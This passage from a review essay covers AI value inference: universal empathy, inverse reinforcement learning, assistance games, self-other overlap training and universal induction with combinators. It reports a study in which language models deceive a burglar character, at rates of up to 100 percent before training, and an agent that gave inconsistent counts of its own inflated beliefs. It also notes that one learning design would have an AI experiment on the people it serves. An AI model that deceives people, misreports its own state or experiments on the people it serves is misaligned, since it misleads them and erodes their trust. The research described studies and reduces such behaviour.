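A state can recur for reasons unrelated to what the adult wants. If the learner locks the door, both agents will stay in the room whether or not the adult wants to. Comparing actions within the same state helps by cancelling whatever makes that state common under all of them, but it doesn't cancel the effect of the action itself. A learner with a good model of the environment could estimate how often the state would recur anyway and subtract that, but the published policy has no such correction. The adult may also come back because something is wrong, as a nurse returns to a patient whose alarm keeps ringing.

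In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) addressed part of this problem: how to tell purposeful movement from random movement. They trained an agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and used that agent as a starting assumption about how other agents behave. Their system then watched a different agent head for one edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random, with no labels to tell them apart. After 35 episodes, the system played the edge game almost as well as the agent it had watched, averaged over five runs. This is good evidence that an agent can use itself as a guide to others, at least when they are built like it. Kuhn and colleagues chose a starting agent similar in structure to the one being watched, and they used only one decoy.

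The empathic policy also requires the learner to experiment on the people it is meant to serve. For example, the learner has to turn the heating off repeatedly to find out whether they mind. An infant AGI's weakness would limit the harm only at first. The learner would also have to repeat the experiments for every new kind of situation, when asking people would often be easier.

### Values and mistakes

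People also return to things they would rather avoid, such as cigarettes. Orseau and colleagues allow for random errors by averaging over every possible error rate when they estimate how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour. Systematic errors are much harder to allow for, because they look like preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that simplicity does not solve this. They split a person's behaviour $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which states what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions, well or badly. An observer sees only the result, $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Consider someone on a diet who orders cake. Three absurd accounts fit everything this person does:

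- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment and always chooses perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always chooses the worst option.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

All three accounts are nearly as short as possible. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to compute it, so the pair can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The absurd accounts add only a few bits to that description. A sensible account, in which the person wants to be healthy but has weak willpower, also has to specify which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that this makes it longer. They do prove that reversing both the planner and the values gives an account of about the same length, in which the person wants to be ill but is bad at achieving it. More observation does not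 help, because they assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters for universal empathy, which chooses models of other agents by their description length. A learner could correctly detect another agent and still adopt the reverse of its values. The 2013 experiments avoided this problem by fixing the adult's planner in advance as SARSA with occasional random actions. Potapov and Rodionov also proposed initially assuming that other agents are universal and have perfect value systems. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and their result means that some are unavoidable.

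The ethical bias might be a good place for such assumptions. Description lengths depend on the reference machine, and the theorem covers only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a planner have short descriptions. A designer could choose a language that gives realistic human errors short descriptions and perverse planners long ones. The bias would then have to contain a theory of human error, which Potapov and Rodionov did not offer.

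### Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. It usually assumes that the agent acts optimally or nearly so, and that the observer already knows which part of the world is the agent. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. The objection also applies to universal empathy, but it disappears if the robot values the state in which that person has coffee. The states in the 2013 experiments were shared in this way. Reconstructing values in a form that keeps track of who gets the coffee is harder.

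Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot's goal is always to maximize the human's reward, and it acts on its current beliefs about what that reward is. The human has a reason to teach the robot, unlike an observed adult in the 2013 design.

In their example, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$ and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would then infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, those items are worth 0.04 less, but the choice can signal near-indifference,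 and the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. This works even if the robot assumes the human chose as if acting alone, because a human acting alone would make one of each only if indifferent between them.

Later work made these games more realistic. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve them and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced a Minecraft building game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, all hidden from the assistant. Assistance games seem better developed than universal empathy, but they specify in advance who the human is, which an agent with universal empathy was supposed to discover for itself.

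### Later work on empathy

Several recent projects draw on theories of human empathy in which the brain uses some of the same processes for oneself and for others. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, applied the idea to language models. They trained each model to process pairs of prompts similarly when the prompts differed only in whether the model or a burglar called Bob wanted to steal something. They then measured how often the model sent Bob to the wrong room in a scenario where it wanted a valuable item for itself.

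| Model | Deceptive answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

Just asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training also reduced deception in a treasure hunt story for the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7 percent of cases. In the burglar scenario, a model succeeds by giving Bob, the burglar, accurate directions. The method makes the model treat Bob more as it treats itself, without inferring what he values or whether anyone should help him.

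Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a game in which Frog and Toad lose energy on rough ground and can help each other. In one network, four units became more active when either character was in distress. Their signals went mainly to a unit that made Frog leap ahead to save itself. A separate unit led to helping by combining some of these signals with others that indicated which character was in trouble. Shared distress alone therefore did not produce help. The training labels also specified when to help, so the network did not have to discover Toad's interests.

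Neither Kuhn and colleagues nor Carauleanu and colleagues cite the 2013 paper, and they seem to have reached similar ideas through psychology and neuroscience.

### What counts as an agent, and whose values count?

Among the questions Potapov and Rodionov raised at the end of their paper but did not try to answer was what should count as an agent. Orseau and colleagues later proposed a test. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent, described by its goal, or a "device", described by its responses to inputs, and updates the odds based on the system's behaviour. The result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that there is still no agreed definition of an agent.

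Another question was how to combine the values of different agents. The 2013 experiments had only one adult, whose values were assumed to be good. With several people, frequency of return is a poor common scale, because someone with more power to steer events would seem to care more. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply when a robot serves several people, and that those people may have reason to mislead it about what they want. Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the goal should be whatever the majority would most likely consider ethical, which leaves minorities unprotected. Some agents also have values that nobody should adopt. When Albarracin and colleagues paired their empathic agent with a selfish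 one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, where the largest possible gap was 5.

Potapov and Rodionov also asked whether the Universe itself has an efficient description as an agent. If it does, a universally empathic agent would adopt the Universe's values, and they did not know what those would be or whether pursuing them would be safe. Requiring the description to be efficient gives some protection. Orseau and colleagues observe that saying a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain its curved path, so it is easier to predict the stone with Newton's laws. Physical laws may also be the easier way to predict the Universe as a whole. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) excludes the Universe by definition, because it requires an agent to be part of a strictly larger system. That would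 not exclude markets or natural selection, which are both part of something larger. People often find it easiest to predict them by treating them as if they had goals, so an empathic agent might adopt those goals as well.

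## Can universal induction be made practical?

Universal empathy requires an agent to find short programs that model the world and the people in it. The empathy experiments gave the agent these models, so it did not have to search for them. A full search would take far too much computation, and Potapov and Rodionov worked for several years, sometimes separately, on reducing the amount needed.

### One program or many?

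The simplest way to reduce the computation is to predict from the shortest program that fits the data and ignore the rest. Solomonoff probability averages over all the programs that fit, so the two methods can give different predictions. Suppose the only programs that fit are a 10-bit program, which predicts that the next bit is 1, and three 11-bit programs, which predict 0. The 10-bit program has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or 2/2048, and the other three have a combined weight of 3/2048. Averaging therefore gives 0 a probability of 60 percent, while an agent that kept only the shortest program would be certain that the next bit is 1.

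Potapov examined the consequences of this choice for AGI without Rodionov, in *Differences between Kolmogorov Complexity and Solomonoff Probability* (Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov, 2012). In their paper on cognitive bias from the same year, Potapov and colleagues accepted that no real agent can sum over infinitely many programs, and that it has to cut them down to a few. To keep the agent from simply forgetting the others, they proposed "uncertain models", which carry simplified information about the alternatives. In the example above, the agent could keep the 10-bit program along with a note that most of the weight is against its next prediction. This would matter for an empathic agent, because the programs it discards might include the correct account of what someone wants.

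### Combinators

The cost of a search also depends on the reference machine, because the constant by which program lengths differ between machines can decide whether the search ever finishes. Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*, tested how much the choice matters. They used combinatory logic, a very small programming language without variables. Its programs consist of combinators, which are symbols with fixed rewriting rules:

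$$
\begin{aligned}
K\,x\,y &\to x \\
S\,x\,y\,z &\to x\,z\,(y\,z) \\
B\,x\,y\,z &\to x\,(y\,z) \\
W\,x\,y &\to x\,y\,y
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x$, $y$ and $z$ stand for any expressions. $K$ throws away its second input, and $W$ uses its second input twice. $S$ and $K$ alone can express every computable function. For example, $SKK$ returns its input unchanged, because $SKKx \to Kx(Kx) \to x$. Adding $B$ and $W$ makes some programs shorter.

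To produce binary strings, Potapov and Rodionov added the symbols 0 and 1, which have no rules and simply remain in the output. With these, $SWW(B0)$ generates an endless string of zeros:

$$
\begin{aligned}
SWW(B0) &\to W(B0)\,(W(B0)) && \text{rule for } S\\
&\to B\,0\,(W(B0))\,(W(B0)) && \text{rule for } W\\
&\to 0\,\big(W(B0)\,(W(B0))\big) && \text{rule for } B
\end{aligned}
$$

The expression inside the large brackets is the one the first step produced, so the same two rules apply to it again. Each round writes another 0.

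Potapov and Rodionov looked for such expressions with a genetic search, which imitates breeding. The program started from 2,000 random expressions, swapped parts between pairs, and sometimes deleted a part or replaced a symbol. It generated 4,000 candidates in each round and kept the best, penalizing length and errors. The population usually settled within 500 rounds.

With only $S$, $K$, 0 and 1, the search easily found expressions that matched a short string of zeros, but these were expressions such as $S00(S00(000))$, which write a fixed number of zeros and stop, so they predicted little. When the researchers lengthened the string to as many as 80 zeros, the search began to find expressions that write zeros endlessly, such as $SSS(SSS)(S(K0))$, though in only about 27 percent of runs. After they added the standard combinators $B$, $W$, $I$ and $C$, it found $SWW(B0)$ or an equivalent on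 every run, within a few tens of rounds.

The number of possible expressions helps explain the difference. The solution with $S$ and $K$ has nine symbols, and about 375 million expressions of that length can be built from a set of four symbols. $SWW(B0)$ has five symbols, and only about 459,000 expressions of that length can be built, even from a set of eight.

The extra combinators did not help on a harder string, which consisted of a 25-bit block followed by the first 20 bits of the same block. The natural continuation was the missing 11010. With the minimal set, every run found an expression that reproduced the string exactly, and most of these expressions also predicted 11010. With the extended set, only about 60 percent of runs succeeded. The solutions they found were shorter, so the failures came from the search. One published solution has 16 symbols, against 17 for its counterpart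 in the minimal set, but there are roughly 4,500 times as many 16-symbol expressions over eight symbols as 17-symbol expressions over four.

Another combinator, $Y$, has the rule $Yx \to x(Yx)$, which repeats its input forever. With it, the search solved the string 010101... in one or two rounds but did worse on the harder string, where the population filled up with short, wrong expressions such as $Y(S0011)$.

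Potapov and Rodionov described the 25-bit block as random, but the search found a pattern in it. Their published solution, $S00(S10(011001(S101)0))$, expands to the 11-bit sequence 01100111010 repeated four times, twice in each copy of the block. Nobody had told the program to look for repetition inside the block, so the result is a small example of what universal induction is for.

The search did poorly on a string that begins 01001000100001, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. It reproduced the string exactly in fewer than 20 percent of attempts, and those solutions did not continue it correctly. The published example reaches a run of six zeros and then continues with 0001, where the pattern calls for seven zeros. Potapov and Rodionov point out that averaging over many programs can predict correctly even when the shortest program does not, but they considered the result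 far from ideal.

Potapov and Rodionov concluded that the best set of combinators depends on both the task and the search method, so nobody can choose it in advance. An agent could build its own set by turning any expression that recurs in several solutions into a new symbol. They left that for later work and compared only sets they had chosen by hand.

The experiments are also far smaller than empathy would need. Specifying one 17-symbol expression over four symbols takes about 59 bits, while the adult agent in the detection test needed hundreds of bits for its learning algorithm alone. Genetic search solved some strings that exhaustive search could not solve in a reasonable time, but the paper gives no reason to expect it to scale from 59 bits to hundreds.

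### Specialization

A general search repeats work that a method designed for one kind of problem can avoid. Potapov and Rodionov developed this idea in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* (2014). They restated it in a later paper, *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization* (2018). They start with a general induction program $S(\mu, x)$. It takes a model class $\mu$, which turns hidden descriptions into data, and searches for the best description of the data $x$. Specialization fixes $\mu$ and produces a faster program $\nu$ that gives the same answers:

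$$\nu = \mathrm{spec}[S,\mu], \qquad \nu[x] = S(\mu,x)\ \text{ for all } x$$

Suppose $\mu$ takes a block of bits and prints it over and over. Given the string 011011011011, the general program tries 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on until it reaches 011, the shortest block that works. A specialized program can shift the string against itself by one place, then two, then three. At three places the overlapping parts match, so the answer is the first three bits. For a block of 20 bits, the general program may need about two million trials, while the specialized one needs 20 comparisons. But the specialized program can't find the pattern in a string whose runs of zeros keep growing.

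Image classifiers and other "discriminative" models, which go straight from data to an answer, are specialized programs in this sense. Potapov and Rodionov say that exact, complete specialization is impossible if $\mu$ is a universal machine, and they doubt that even an approximate version could write good programs without any search. In 2018 they tried a compromise that kept the search but trained part of it.

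They compared two neural networks. One received a problem and had to output the solution directly. The other received the problem and two imperfect solutions and had to output a better one. They used this second network in a genetic algorithm to replace crossover, the usual random mixing of two parent solutions.

The first task was to find the minimum of a quadratic function of five variables. The direct network gave decent but imperfect answers. The trained crossover quickly reached the same quality and then kept improving, and it was faster and more precise than an ordinary genetic algorithm. On systems of five linear equations, the direct network did badly. The trained crossover solved them in a few generations, much faster than the ordinary algorithm, but its final answers were slightly less precise on average.

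In the third task, search was unnecessary. The direct network received 20 labelled points from two groups and had to output the settings of a simple classifier. The resulting classifiers were right 98.45 percent of the time, compared with 98.37 percent for a standard software package.

These results support partial specialization as a way to speed up numerical search, but they provide little evidence about universal induction, because none of the tasks involved searching for programs. Both networks also performed poorly on problems outside their training range. A network that received only one imperfect solution did about as well as the one that received two, so combining parents contributed little. Potapov and Rodionov thought that crossover might matter more on harder tasks, or if they trained the network as part of the whole search instead of rewarding it for a single good step.

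### OpenCog Hyperon and MeTTa

At SingularityNET, Potapov joined a larger project with a different design. OpenCog Hyperon is a software framework in which many AI methods share one store of knowledge, the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues describe this store as a metagraph, a network whose links can themselves be connected by other links. Hyperon's programming language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. A MeTTa program consists of expressions in the Atomspace and works by finding patterns there and rewriting them. Here is a short example:

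```
(Parent Tom Bob)
(Parent Bob Ann)
(= (grandparent $x)
   (match &self (, (Parent $g $p) (Parent $p $x)) $g))
!(grandparent Ann)
```

The first two lines store facts. The next two define a rule that searches the current Atomspace (`&self`) for `$g`, a parent of a parent of `$x`. The exclamation mark makes the interpreter evaluate the last line immediately, which returns Tom. The rule is stored in the Atomspace with the facts, so a running program can find and change its own rules.

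Potapov contributed to the MeTTa language itself. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) starts from his description of MeTTa and gives the language a mathematical form. The 2023 overview of Hyperon lists Goertzel as the primary author and the others, including Potapov, in alphabetical order, so it is hard to tell how much of the wider design is Potapov's.

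Potapov and Rodionov connected their search methods with Goertzel's ideas, though not with Hyperon. In the 2018 paper they noted that trainable crossover resembled the "magician systems" in an earlier book by Goertzel, who had described them as a generalized genetic algorithm. They called the convergence interesting but said the motivation and technical details were completely different.

SingularityNET and its partners presented a first alpha version of Hyperon at Web Summit in Lisbon. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, Goertzel said that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now extremely fast but that the framework needed more work. In 2026 the project produced OmegaClaw. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first result of Hyperon that an ordinary person can easily chat with. Patrick Hammer wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a few lines of TypeScript.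 Ordinary language models handle the conversation, with a thin layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top.

Goertzel was impressed when an OmegaClaw agent criticized his mathematical paper on honesty by citing its own record of inflated beliefs about itself. The evidence is weaker than he suggests. The agent first reported that an outside challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but later put the number at two. It had written code to check its beliefs for contradictions, but did not yet use it in regular operation. Goertzel himself says the agent is not a human-level AGI.

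Potapov has kept publishing on AGI. The computer science bibliography dblp lists *The Role of LLMs in AGI*, which he wrote with Vita Potapova for the 2025 AGI conference, and RankDBLP lists a 2026 preprint he wrote with Oleg Shcherbakov and Ivan Kravchenko.

### Can non-universal parts make a universal intelligence?

In 2012, Potapov and colleagues claimed that no combination of non-universal functions would produce a universal intelligence. Potapov and Rodionov made a similar claim in 2018, writing that no fixed set of non-universal methods was sufficient for AGI. Language-model agents now provide a test of these claims, because they combine a trained neural network with memory, files and a computer for running programs.

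Their performance seems to count against the claim. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, with the standard software around it, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Giving an existing model a better memory therefore made a very large difference, as the builders of cognitive architectures would have expected. Agents are also moving into AI development. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) say that the best agents are beginning to improve the systems through which they operate. The paper offers six tasks for measuring this, from training a model to managing a cluster of computers.

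But these agents can write and run programs, and a language such as Python can express any computable hypothesis. Even if the neural network is limited, an agent that uses it to propose programs and then tests them is searching a universal space. Rodionov's game-playing agent works this way. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) describes another such agent, which uses GPT-5.2 to write programs that reproduce visual patterns. If a program fails, the model gets up to five chances to correct it, and it can reuse its helper functions in later attempts. These saved functions are similar to the growing library of combinators that Potapov and Rodionov wanted to automate in 2013.

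The ability to run programs makes the claim defensible but weak. If adding a Python interpreter is enough to make a system universal, the claim rules out hardly any design that someone would want to build. Potapov and colleagues had already allowed for this route. They wrote that one could either add universality to a cognitive architecture or make a universal model efficient, and they chose to work on the second.

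In hindsight, that choice looks worse than the claim. The strongest agents came from training large networks on human data and then giving them tools, not from adding shortcuts to a small universal core. Even writing programs is not always necessary, as Rodionov found with the version of his agent that only described the games in words. An agent that can write notes and reread them may still be universal in principle if its memory can grow without limit, but building one did not require starting from Solomonoff's theory.

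Direct search for short programs has also made progress. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system without neural networks that uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress its data. It solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, but Case and Danger conclude that the combination works better than either method alone.
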